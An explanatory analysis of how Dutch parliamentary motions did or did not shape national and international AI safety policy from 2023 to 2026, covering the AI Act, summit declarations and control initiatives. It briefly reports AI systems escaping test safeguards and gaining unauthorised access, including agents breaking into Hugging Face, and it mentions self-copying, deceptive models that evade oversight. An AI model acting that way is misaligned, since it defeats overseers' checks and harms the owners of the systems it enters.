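Dassen does not seem to have needed a motion for the institute. He proposed it in the general political debate, and Jetten responded positively on the second day, 17 September 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that the prime minister wanted a Dutch AI safety institute like those in other European countries. He preferred to set it up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which already had their own. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) also described him as backing a Dutch institute.

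Working with those three countries would help with staff and access. But a joint institute would be slower to set up, and the partners would have to agree on who may see the test results, because results that show how to get a virus recipe out of a model are themselves dangerous.

The cabinet's language was more cautious by 6 November, when it published its vision of AI. It was now exploring whether to set up an institute on the British model, and an advisory report was due in December, Gore-Langton reported. Jetten had not necessarily changed his mind, since it makes sense to find out what an institute would cost and do before promising one. But the cabinet remains free to decide against it, and without a motion the House has no formal request to cite if that happens.

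IO+ wrote that the institute could spot new risks, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, in time and deal with them. Both examples involve people misusing AI, which is also the focus of most of the intelligence services' analysis. A full copy of the British institute would also test for loss of control. An institute built around those two examples might not, so members who want such tests would have to insist on them when the report arrives.

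(The Delta Instituut's planned "AI impact and safety institute" is a separate project.)

### A vision with one amount in it

The institute is a small part of the vision, whose title means "choosing AI for everyone". According to IO+, the cabinet wants to develop and use AI responsibly, have access to advanced AI without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and steer the changes AI brings in line with public values. It chose five fields where it expects the most from AI: health care, energy, food, security and high-tech industry.

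Most of the domestic plans aim to get more people and companies to use AI. The cabinet wants an online marketplace where organisations can find approved AI applications, fewer obstacles for small businesses, and an AI "factory" in Groningen that gives companies, researchers and public bodies access to computing power. A plan for the computing power the country needs will follow in early 2027.

On safety, the cabinet warned of hackers and disinformation, and announced an action programme for digital resilience. An initiative called Prometheus is to produce AI tools for cyber security. These could reduce the damage from a catastrophic cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carried it out. Neither Gore-Langton nor IO+ reported any measure aimed at AI that people can no longer correct or stop.

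When presenting the vision, Aerdts did ask, "where do we draw the line?" The cabinet has so far answered that the AI Act bans certain uses and that not everything technically possible is desirable. Citizens can give their views on AI's opportunities and limits through a government website in 2027 and 2028. That is a reasonable way to decide whether AI belongs in a classroom, but rather slow for deciding what to do about dangerous models, given that the cabinet itself thinks AI is already changing society.

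As Gore-Langton noted, the only sum in the vision is the €120 million the cabinet will spend on joining a European AI project, starting in 2027. The cabinet had set this amount aside in September. The money is meant for new technology and infrastructure, and to strengthen the Dutch and European AI industry, so it is not a budget for a safety institute. The cabinet also wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment", but gave no figures.

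Dassen called the vision "a toothless tiger". He told the broadcaster NOS that AI should be a top priority and that it isn't one without a budget. Gore-Langton reported no reply from the cabinet.

Dassen was too harsh if taken literally, because €120 million is a budget of a kind. Three days before the vision came out, the finance ministers had also offered €3 million for AI plans in 2027, rising to €10 million a year from 2030, and said they were trying to meet Volt's wishes. But Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the money would pay for. The offer was also part of a tax plan that the minority cabinet still had to get through parliament.

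His criticism is stronger when applied to safety alone. The cabinet could hardly fund an institute before deciding to have one, but it could have reserved money in case the advice was positive. Even if all of the €3 million went to an institute, it would pay for perhaps twenty specialists and little computing power. The British began with £100 million. A joint institute, which Jetten prefers, may therefore be the only affordable way to do serious testing.

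The advisory report had apparently not been published by 5 December. If the report recommends an institute, the cabinet could use the money it offered Volt, provided parliament approves that money, or seek more in the spring, when Dutch cabinets normally revise the budget.

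## Did the motions change the Dutch position in the European Union?

There is no evidence that a motion changed the Dutch position on the AI Act's duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Those duties are the part of EU law that matters most for catastrophic risk. The Act's preamble lists risks such as help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems controlling models that depart from what people intended. The cabinet already wanted rules for such models when the House voted on AI motions on 18 October 2023, and the motion the House adopted that day was about something else. Ministers followed the House on other parts of the Act, such as those on the algorithms that decide what people see on social media.

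### How does the House steer a minister before a Council meeting?

Ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws in the Council, where the digital ministers meet as the Telecom Council. When the European Commission proposes a law, a working group of Dutch officials writes an assessment, the BNC fiche, with the position the cabinet intends to take. Before each Council meeting, the cabinet also sends the House an agenda with the Dutch position on the main items. The committee can ask written questions about it, and members can then request a two-minute debate to table motions to change the position. For a meeting planned for 23 and 24 March 2026, the agenda was due on 27 February, the questions on 10 March and the answers on 17 March, which would have left members less than a week to pass a motion in response to the answers.

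Either chamber can also place a scrutiny reservation on a proposal, which keeps the minister from committing the country until parliament has discussed it.

All of this works best early on. Once the Council and the European Parliament have each settled a position, they negotiate with each other and the Commission in a "trilogue", where the country that holds the Council presidency speaks for all the governments. The AI Act had reached that stage by the autumn of 2023, when Spain held the presidency, so a Dutch minister could do little more than lobby the Spanish. The cabinet also kept telling the House that negotiating positions were not public. Outsiders can read what ministers told the House they were arguing for, but not what Dutch diplomats said in Brussels.

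### The motion of 18 October 2023

In motion no. 1041, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked only for a study of a Dutch advisory body on AI. The motion concerns what to do until there are rules, not what the rules should be. It is easy to mistake for an instruction on the Dutch position in the EU because the House files it among the papers for the Telecom Council.

The motion could hardly have influenced the ministers' meeting in León. Van Huffelen told members that the ministers would take no decisions there the following week and that the AI Act was not on their agenda, according to the Tweede Kamer's debate record, *Telecomraad (informeel) 23-24 oktober 2023* (2023). She left the decision on the motion to the House and linked it to her planned rapid response team. The motion mentions only advice, but she said the team should also be able to intervene.

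A real instruction on the Act looks different. In November 2022 Dekker-Abdulaziz, Leijten and Ceder (2022), in *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, asked the cabinet to argue in the Telecom Council for a public register of all high-risk AI systems used by government, and for deleting exceptions in two articles that they identified by number. (The House gives most of its Telecom Council papers this same title, so it recurs below.)

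On 18 October, Van Weerdenburg of the PVV tabled motion no. 1040, which asked the government to shift its attention from AI models to the risks of their applications, and to argue for a narrow definition of general-purpose AI in the AI Act. Van Huffelen advised against it. She said the cabinet wanted a broad definition and wanted to look at the risks of foundation models (the large models on which companies build products such as ChatGPT) as well as the risks of the products.

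This was the most important choice in the debate for catastrophic risk, because a model that can help design a virus is dangerous whatever purpose it is sold for. The House rejected the motion, so the Dutch position did not change. Its records show that three of the four governing parties, the VVD, D66 and CDA, voted against the motion, as did GroenLinks, the PvdA, Volt, DENK and the Party for the Animals. The fourth governing party, the ChristenUnie, voted for it, as did the SP.

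### What did the cabinet want for the largest models?

The cabinet held this position before the debate. In answers of 2 October, published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), it listed rules for large multi-purpose AI systems, such as transparency requirements, among the subjects it was watching in the negotiations.

Two days after the vote, the cabinet explained its position more fully in reply to the PVV, which thought it much too early to restrict these techniques by law. The PVV wanted the Netherlands to side with Germany, which had circulated a paper on the subject in September. The cabinet partly agreed with the PVV, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (2023). It preferred to define AI by what people can use it for, because a definition based on a model's technical features would quickly become outdated. But it thought that some complex systems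 could pose risks in any context, and it called public unease about them justified.

A month later the negotiations were in trouble. France, Germany and Italy wanted what the news site Euractiv called "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. On 21 November, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen told the House that the Dutch position was unchanged (*Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, 2023). D66 members then asked for a promise that the Netherlands would still consider self-regulation through codes of conduct insufficient. The answer came on 1 December, in a second document with the same title (Tweede Kamer, 2023). It is the fullest account of what the cabinet wanted, and it differs from the October account in several respects.

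| Subject | 20 October 2023 | 1 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | Compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct is one option | Codes alone are not enough, but they may fill in the details of legal duties |
| Reducing risks | Some duties work better for the specific system than for the model inside it | Preferably a legal duty, at least for makers of larger and more complex models |
| Transparency | More information for developers who build on others' models | Requirements for all foundation models |
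| Supervision | External audits or checks by supervisors are another option | Strong and clearly organised European supervision |

The Dutch position had therefore changed more than "unchanged" suggests. The cabinet had always wanted some rules for these models, but in six weeks it went from listing compulsory self-regulation as a possibility to rejecting it as insufficient. It also wanted "systemic risks" to include risks to public safety, which is the closest these answers come to mentioning catastrophe.

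A motion is unlikely to have caused the cabinet's position on foundation models. In its October answers, the cabinet credited motions by name on several other parts of the Act but named none in either answer on foundation models, though it had good reason to credit one if it could. D66's written question is a more likely cause, because it already contained much of the answer D66 wanted. A written question needs no majority, and a caretaker cabinet with a D66 state secretary had little reason to disappoint the party.

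Another possible explanation is that the Dutch answer became firmer because the negotiations had made the question more precise. In October the cabinet wrote that it would consider supporting new proposals from the Spanish presidency, the Commission or other governments. By late November the Commission had proposed a compromise, which SP members asked about, and the paper from France, Germany and Italy had forced other governments to say whether codes of conduct would be enough. Without the negotiating papers, it is impossible to tell how much the D66 question contributed.

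The Netherlands ended up opposing France and Germany, so its position cannot be explained as following its larger neighbours. On 8 December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most powerful models, with codes of practice as a way to comply. This was close to what both the cabinet and the European Parliament had wanted, but the Parliament had much more power over the outcome.

### The motions ministers did act on

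D66 members counted four motions that the cabinet had raised in the AI Act negotiations. The October answers describe what the Netherlands did about three of them, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

| Motion | Request | Dutch action |
|---|---|---|
| 30821, no. 193, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz | Work in Europe for a ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms, for example through the AI Act | Told the presidency it wanted to support the Parliament, which proposed to treat those of the largest platforms as high-risk |
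| 30821, no. 185, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski | A watermark on AI-generated material that draws on copyrighted sources | Raised the idea with the Spanish presidency |
| 21501-33, no. 987, Leijten (SP) | A duty to tell people when a high-risk algorithm is used in decisions about them | Went on arguing for it |

The motion on recommendation algorithms comes closest to having changed the Dutch position. It asked for a specific position, and Van Huffelen wrote in her letter of 7 November (Tweede Kamer, *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, 2023) that the Netherlands had approached the presidency "in accordance with the motion". The position also seems to have been new, since the proposal to list these algorithms as high-risk came from the European Parliament and was not in the text the governments had agreed on. But Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked for a ban, while "high-risk"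 means that a company may use a system if it meets certain conditions. Van Huffelen nevertheless declared the motion discharged, a month before the negotiations ended. In the final Act, recommendation algorithms are not on the high-risk list.

Leijten's motion did not change the Dutch position. The cabinet told the SP that it had argued in the Council for the duty in the motion before the House adopted it. The governments' text did not include the duty. It is in the final Act because the European Parliament proposed a similar one, which covers companies as well as public bodies.

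The effect of the watermark motion is harder to judge. The request was so specific that the cabinet probably would not have thought of it unprompted, and the cabinet wrote that it had followed the motion's wording. But the only action it reported was bringing the idea to Spain's attention. D66 members remained dissatisfied because the draft Act required users to state that content was artificial, and the next person to share the content could leave that statement out.

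Two of these motions had the advantage that the European Parliament backed something similar. A motion on catastrophic risk could have had the same advantage, because the Parliament had also proposed direct duties for makers of foundation models. A member of the House worried about loss of control could have asked the cabinet in one sentence to support those duties, and ministers would have found the request easy to act on. Only two members spoke in the debate of 18 October, and neither made that request.

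### Carrying out the rules, 2024 and 2025

The next opportunity came after the Act was finished, while many of its details were still undecided. In June 2024 Van Huffelen answered the House's questions about artificial general intelligence, in the Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2024). She wrote that the government would follow developments closely, but she did not announce a strategy. If models showed signs of general intelligence, she wrote, the risks could of course count as systemic. Their makers would then have to meet the Act's duties for such risks, which include testing whether the models' safeguards can withstand attempts to get round them.

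The Netherlands was thus relying on EU law and the makers' own assessments for the most serious risks. How demanding the law would be depended heavily on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which nobody had written yet. Van Huffelen made a similar point about a milder problem, writing that the codes and guidelines would partly determine whether a model that keeps spreading false information poses a systemic risk.

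Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the code and finished it in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess, among other things, whether a model could help people make biological weapons and whether people could lose control of it. Governments could comment through the AI Board, where their representatives advise the Commission. About a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups also commented during the drafting, so the Dutch contribution is almost impossible to separate from the others. There is no sign of a motion that told ministers what to argue for while the code was being drafted. Dassen's complaints about what the drafters had left out came almost a year after they had finished.

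Changes of cabinet might have mattered more than the motions, but the PVV took over the digitalisation portfolio only in July 2024, after governments had adopted the Act. The party's motion for a narrow definition had failed in October 2023, and a state secretary who disagreed with the rules for large models could not easily have reopened them after adoption.

Members' interest in European AI was often economic. A motion by Martens-America, for example, concerned the Dutch place in European AI development. An undated memo by the economic ministry's Directie Europese en Internationale Zaken covers a Telecom Council at which the cabinet meant to fulfil part of that motion.

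In the Netherlands, the main task was to decide who would enforce the Act. Aerdts presented the plan on 20 April 2026 in a letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). Ten Dutch authorities would supervise products ranging from toys and lifts to software that assesses students, with the data protection authority taking the largest share. The cabinet accepted that the necessary law would be late. The letter fulfilled a promise made in debate in September 2025, not a motion.

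None of the ten will supervise general-purpose models, because the Act gives that job to the European Commission. Amendments to the Dutch bill therefore won't affect how anyone checks a model for dangerous abilities. To change those checks, members of the House would have to get ministers to press the Commission.

### The package that loosened the Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act before most of it applied. Its "AI omnibus" would postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 until the technical standards that companies need were ready, or until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. A second omnibus would change the rules on personal data. The duties for makers of the most powerful models would largely stay the same.

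The AI omnibus still affects control over AI because it postpones one of the high-risk duties, human supervision of AI in critical infrastructure. Aerdts had cited this duty to Zwinkels on 29 April 2026 to reassure the House. Negotiators agreed on the omnibus a week later, on 6 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026).

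Kathmann and Dassen tabled a motion on the package within two weeks of its publication. In the debate of 2 December 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad d.d. 5 december 2025* (2025), they asked the government to make two Dutch conditions known in Europe. Citizens' fundamental rights had to remain as well protected as they were, and technology companies should never collect Europeans' data to train AI without their consent. The House adopted the motion, no. 1173. It is a clear instruction, but it concerns privacy and rights and has little to do with catastrophe.

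The cabinet's response was much less clear. In *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, Karremans and Van Marum (2026) wrote on 12 January that they had serious concerns about several changes to data protection law and would press the Commission for a thorough analysis of the effects. On consent, they pointed out that companies may already train AI on personal data without it in some circumstances, and said that the Netherlands had asked the Commission further questions. They did not say that the Netherlands had adopted either condition.

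The motion made a specific request, and the ministers discussed it by name, but it is unclear whether it made a difference. *Fiche*, the BNC fiche by then foreign minister Van Weel (2025), is dated 12 December, ten days after members tabled the motion. Officials may have sharpened its passages on data protection because of the motion, or they may have had the same concerns all along. GroenLinks-PvdA members were evidently not satisfied. In April they asked how the cabinet was carrying out the motion and under what conditions it would refuse to support the package, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie* (2026).

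The motions came late, as the governments had already settled their joint position on the AI omnibus on 13 March. The House's temporary committee on fundamental rights, which the digital affairs committee had asked for advice on the delay, reported only in April (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Using that advice, El Boujdaini and Van den Berg, who followed the package on the committee's behalf, warned that high-risk systems put on the market between the old and new dates might never have to meet the Act's requirements unless their makers changed them significantly. A motion on this in February could have reached the minister before the governments agreed, but by April it could only have asked the minister to lobby the presidency.

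Another question in the same set is closer to catastrophic risk. GroenLinks-PvdA asked whether the cabinet would commission a study of scenarios for AI's long-term development, and cited *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Six Dijkstra had asked for scenarios two years earlier. Neither request concerned the Dutch position in the Council.

### Why did the cabinet support a looser Act?

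The Dutch had been moving in this direction for some time, although the Commission's proposal is the obvious explanation for their support, since without it there would have been nothing to support. In December 2024, almost a year before the omnibus, the Netherlands suggested that the Telecom Council discuss better digital rules for small and medium-sized businesses, according to a report in the papers of the Tweede Kamer. It proposed that governments could bring examples of legal definitions that contradicted each other.

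Businesses wanted a delay as well as clearer definitions. In July 2025, ASML was among dozens of European companies that publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act. France and Germany called for a one-year delay of the high-risk rules the day before the Commission presented its package. A Dutch government that opposed the delay would have had few allies, even if neither ASML nor Germany dictated its position.

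The House did not firmly oppose relaxing the rules either. In the debate in which Kathmann and Dassen tabled their conditions, the CDA asked the minister for a list of rules the government could scrap or relax to speed up innovation. The minister could have concluded from the debate as a whole that members wanted fewer rules and the same protection, which is also how the Commission described its proposal.

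After the change of cabinet in February 2026, the Jetten cabinet kept to the fiche it had inherited from the Schoof cabinet. In its letter of 9 March, it wrote that it could support several of the changes because they made the Act easier to comply with while leaving its goals intact. It did not accept all of them, and it preferred fixed dates for the delay to a date that depended on a later Commission decision. In the version printed by the Tweede Kamer (2026), it called reducing the regulatory burden an important priority and was positive about the result it expected.

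That letter also describes the only clear case of parliament constraining the cabinet on the omnibus. The Senate had placed a scrutiny reservation on both proposals. Unless the Senate lifted it, the cabinet would have to enter a reservation about a Council position it liked. The EU governments adopted that position four days later.

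## Did the motions change what the Netherlands said at summits and in treaty talks?

In the autumn of 2026 the Netherlands signed two international statements on keeping advanced AI under human control. Both call for more than the texts it had signed at earlier AI summits, but other governments initiated them and neither mentions a House motion. One motion did clearly affect foreign policy. In July 2026 the cabinet published an international AI strategy and credited it to Six Dijkstra's 2024 motion, though the strategy does not mention the danger he had raised, that people could lose control of AI.

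### Four summits without a strategy

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026.

| Summit | What the Netherlands signed | Catastrophe or loss of control in the text | Where the House's requests stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Both | Motions on research, a vision and advisers, none with a position on catastrophic risk |
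| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | Loss of control, in some detail | Six Dijkstra's motion had received its final wording a week earlier |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Neither | Threat analysis delivered, strategy outstanding |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's impact (apparently) | Not a main theme | Strategy still in preparation |

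Van Huffelen attended the Bletchley summit. In the summit's declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of unintended problems in controlling them. The Netherlands signed it almost six months before Six Dijkstra tabled his motion, so the House's later actions did not introduce the subject into Dutch diplomacy.

But the signature is weak evidence of what the cabinet itself believed, because Britain hosted the summit and led the drafting, and governments as different as those of the United States and China accepted the result. When Rajkowski asked the following April what the Netherlands was arguing for in such talks, Van Huffelen did not tell her.

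In Seoul, the Netherlands did not join the declaration issued by a smaller group of leaders, but it signed the broader statement by ministers. That statement is more specific than the Bletchley text, describing AI that evades human oversight, deceives people or copies itself without permission. The ministers wanted to work out thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe.

The next summit, in Paris, was supposed to build on this, but the French hosts gave more attention to investment, work and energy use. The closing statement contains no thresholds, and about sixty countries signed it, including the Netherlands. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text did too little about national security. The Dutch could also have refused to sign without the thresholds. Six Dijkstra's motion did not instruct them to, because it asked for a strategy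 and left its positions to the cabinet.

Prime Minister Dick Schoof went to a summit in New Delhi less than a week before his caretaker cabinet left office. The summit was mostly about spreading AI's benefits to more countries. The Dutch government had told the House two months earlier that the forthcoming strategy would help it decide how ambitious to be on AI abroad, but it had not made that decision before the summit.

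### Where the Dutch did take the lead

Dutch diplomats have shown much more initiative on military AI. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first conference on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) in The Hague. It organised the series with South Korea, which hosted the second conference in 2024. Governments at the first conference issued a call to action, and the two countries followed it up with the first UN resolution on the subject, according to the Dutch government's *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution*. A General Assembly committee adopted the resolution on 6 November 2024, and the full Assembly adopted it in December.

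The Netherlands also chairs the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. The group discusses how existing law, including the laws of war, applies to weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and whether countries need new agreements.

The general AI motions of 2023 cannot have caused any of this, because members tabled them about six weeks after the conference in The Hague.

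The government explained the resolution by asking who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, whether people can trust it with life-and-death decisions, and how to prevent a new arms race. The first two questions mostly concern a single weapon in a particular fight. A drone that attacks the wrong building is in a sense out of control, and people may die, but the army can ground the rest of the fleet.

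The arms race is closer to catastrophic risk, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to hand more decisions to AI and to test it less. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and at the 2024 conference governments endorsed a document calling for human control over decisions to use them. The military talks therefore touch on catastrophic risk, since AI might help to start or speed up a war.

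Agreements on military AI leave out most of what worries people about superintelligence, because civilian companies build the most capable models. Such an agreement would not have applied to OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. The United States and China submitted the UN resolutions on civilian AI.

The Dutch record on military AI makes it harder to excuse inaction by saying that a country of this size can't start anything. With one partner, the Netherlands went from a conference to a UN resolution in 21 months. Finland and Norway, however, initiated the call by a group of leaders in September 2026 for control of the most advanced civilian models.

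### The strategy of July 2026

On 3 July 2026 the foreign minister, the trade minister and Aerdts sent parliament the international AI strategy. Their covering letter to the Senate said that the strategy carries out Tweede Kamer motion no. 1160, Six Dijkstra's motion as amended on 14 May 2024. The strategy also fulfilled a November 2025 promise to Senator Van Rooijen. The previous Dutch government had already linked the strategy to the motion in December 2025. No other motion that mentions losing control of AI has received such explicit credit in official foreign policy papers.

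The letter is less convincing about the motion's other request. The ministers wrote that the intelligence services' December 2024 analysis had already met it, but that analysis lacks the resilience measures the House had asked for.

The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* has twelve lines of action, four each on competitiveness, reducing dependence on others, and responsible and safe use. The cabinet listed risks including cyberattacks and disinformation, systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, and fundamental changes in warfare. It also listed the energy and space that data centres need, the erosion of human autonomy, and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

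The phrase "behave unpredictably" is the closest the text comes to mentioning loss of control, but the two are different problems, since an unpredictable system may still shut down when told to. The cabinet based its list of risks on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts that covers loss of control separately, so the drafters evidently knew of the subject and chose not to name it. The Dutch government's English announcement narrowed the list further, to dependence on a few foreign suppliers and the use of AI by criminals and hostile states for attacks and disinformation.

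Six Dijkstra had wanted diplomacy to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide. These parts of the strategy fit that request best:

- With like-minded countries, the Netherlands will explore "compute governance", meaning supervision of the powerful computing infrastructure that advanced AI needs, to limit misuse and escalation.
- It will seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testers in several countries compare their methods.
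- It will look into whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible.
- It will work for international agreements on the safe development of AI, access to it and the response to a crisis.

The military talks appear in the strategy as well, so the cabinet can count work it was already doing towards the motion.

Two of these items, compute governance and the safety institute, also affect how much credit Dassen deserves. On 18 June he had proposed research into verifying the use of AI chips, which is closely related to compute governance. But the strategy came out only fifteen days later, and ministries usually need longer than that to agree on a text, so his paper probably didn't influence it. Officials were also already considering the safety institute some ten weeks before he raised it in September's general political debate, where he obtained a clearer statement of support from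 Jetten.

The evidence that Six Dijkstra's motion led to the strategy is about as strong as evidence of a motion's influence gets. He asked for a document that did not exist, and two cabinets named his motion as the reason for writing it. A later cabinet might still have written something similar without the motion, because an advisory council on foreign affairs had also urged a more integrated international approach in June 2025.

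There is evidence that the motion led to a strategy, but it is harder to show that it changed the Dutch position. Before July 2026 the Netherlands already supported the AI Act, took part in the military talks and signed summit texts about controlling AI. The plans for computing infrastructure and the testing network may be new, but the cabinet did not connect either to the concern about autonomous systems in the motion. One of the strategy's main aims was to secure access to the most advanced models. A country that wants this access can still argue for limits on the models, but it has to be more careful about offending the companies and governments that control them.

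The strategy also took more than two years, during which the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits were held and the cabinet changed twice. The cabinet will report to the House on progress every two years, so the first report is due in mid-2028. The cabinet acknowledged that AI develops faster than governments can reach agreements about it, and members who take that seriously will probably not want to wait that long.

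### Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea

The cabinet's November vision of AI was more specific about partners. Gore-Langton reported that the cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which it called "middle powers". It also wants "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China.

Dassen had wanted medium-sized countries to start his treaty coalition, but the list doesn't show that the cabinet had adopted his plan. The July strategy already mentions cooperation with like-minded middle powers, in a passage about supply chains for chips, raw materials and cloud services. A government could want South Korea as a partner because it makes memory chips, without having a view on superintelligence.

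Still, the choice of countries could help with safety. All four belong to the testing network that the Netherlands wants to join, and each has a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. If the Dutch institute goes ahead, it could learn from countries that have done this work on a smaller budget than Britain's.

The vision also notes that the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, the American-led chip pact. Membership brings the Netherlands closer to the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. But the pact's purpose is to secure supply, and more chips for its members would, if anything, speed up AI development. Gore-Langton's account of the vision doesn't link membership to safety or to a request from the House.

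### A call for control

The strongest Dutch statement on controlling AI came eleven weeks after the strategy. On 21 September Jetten was one of 22 leaders behind the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). ("Frontier" models are the most advanced ones.) The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got round the safeguards of tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for three things:

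1. Companies should have to test models before releasing them, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring countries together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

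The first two largely match the AI Act's duties for the largest models, so Dutch support for them is unsurprising. But that support is somewhat at odds with the answers of 1 June, in which Van Weel and Aerdts had told the House that it was too early for further duties to report on incidents and misuse.

The proposal for an institution departs more from earlier Dutch policy. In July the cabinet had complained that international talks on AI were fragmented, and had promised to judge new initiatives critically and resist duplication. Now its prime minister wanted countries to consider a new body. The summer's events are the obvious explanation, because the leaders began by mentioning systems that had escaped their tests.

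The proposal is also cautious, because the institution would call countries together when a model crosses a threshold but has no stated power to stop the model. The cabinet could therefore sign the call in September and reject a ban on superintelligence in October without contradicting itself.

On 17 September, in the debate where he backed a safety institute, Jetten said that the Netherlands would talk to like-minded countries at the UN the following week about much tighter rules for AI. Nieuws.nl reported that the United States and China would not take part. It also reported that on 16 September Bontenbal had told Dassen that the CDA would support a request for a full debate on AI.

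Dassen probably did not push Jetten into signing. Jetten was more likely telling the House about something already under way, because the call appeared four days later with leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission behind it, and officials rarely collect so many signatures in four days. The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) describes the call as the work of Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister.

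The call resembles Dassen's June paper in that medium-sized countries take the lead, verification matters, and the great powers can join later. But these ideas are common in the field, the House had not voted on his paper, and the cabinet sent its *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* only on 25 September, after Jetten had signed. The case that Dassen made it politically easy for Jetten to sign is stronger. When an opposition leader complains that the government is doing too little about AI, and a coalition party wants a serious debate, a prime minister runs little risk at home by supporting international controls. Such influence is real, but it leaves almost no trace in the records.

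Twenty-one countries had joined the call by 22 September, when the Dutch government also published it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not. Almost all the companies that train the most advanced models are based in the United States or China.

### The Paris Call

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next statement, which the press called the Paris Call. The Netherlands and eight other countries signed it on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Early reports counted only six countries. The Netherlands seems to have been one of them, since the keywords for *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) include it with Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland and Norway.

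The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) names "loss of control" as a risk that could arise from growing autonomy or misaligned models. The signatories want a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. The framework would also cover misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI.

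The developers' promise to build in ways of shutting models down may interest the House most. It covers training and internal use as well as products on sale, so it partly fills the gap in the European rules that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. However, the developers promised this only for operations "within their control", which leaves out the case Six Dijkstra had worried about, in which the off switch no longer works.

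*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the call was too weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company could sign without changing anything. The text also sets no deadlines and defines no level of risk as unacceptable everywhere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

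On the day of the signing, Dassen tabled his motion on liability for damage by AI models. In Paris the governments recognised that the law must make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The motion and the declaration are very similar on this point, but diplomats had negotiated the declaration before the House could have voted on the motion. The declaration might now influence the House, because Dassen can point out that the Netherlands has already accepted the principle. He could make the same argument about whistleblowers. In June he had complained that European rules protected them too weakly, and in Paris governments committed to offering confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation.

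None of the text mentions a national parliament, but international declarations hardly ever do, so the omission proves little. A letter to the House crediting a motion for the Dutch signature would be much better evidence of the motion's influence. The July letter shows that ministers are quite willing to give such credit when they have a motion to carry out.

### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The best guide to the Dutch position is the call Jetten had signed two months earlier. He had supported the idea of an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, which is much of what Guterres wanted.

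The deadline is the harder part, because Jetten had agreed to "explore" an institution, which a government can do for years. The July strategy also gives the cabinet a reason to hesitate, since it favours a few coalitions with like-minded countries over more overlapping UN processes. A motion asking the cabinet to support the framework and the one-year deadline would be much more specific than the 2024 motion. Members could also check the result, because the Netherlands would have to say publicly whether it agreed.
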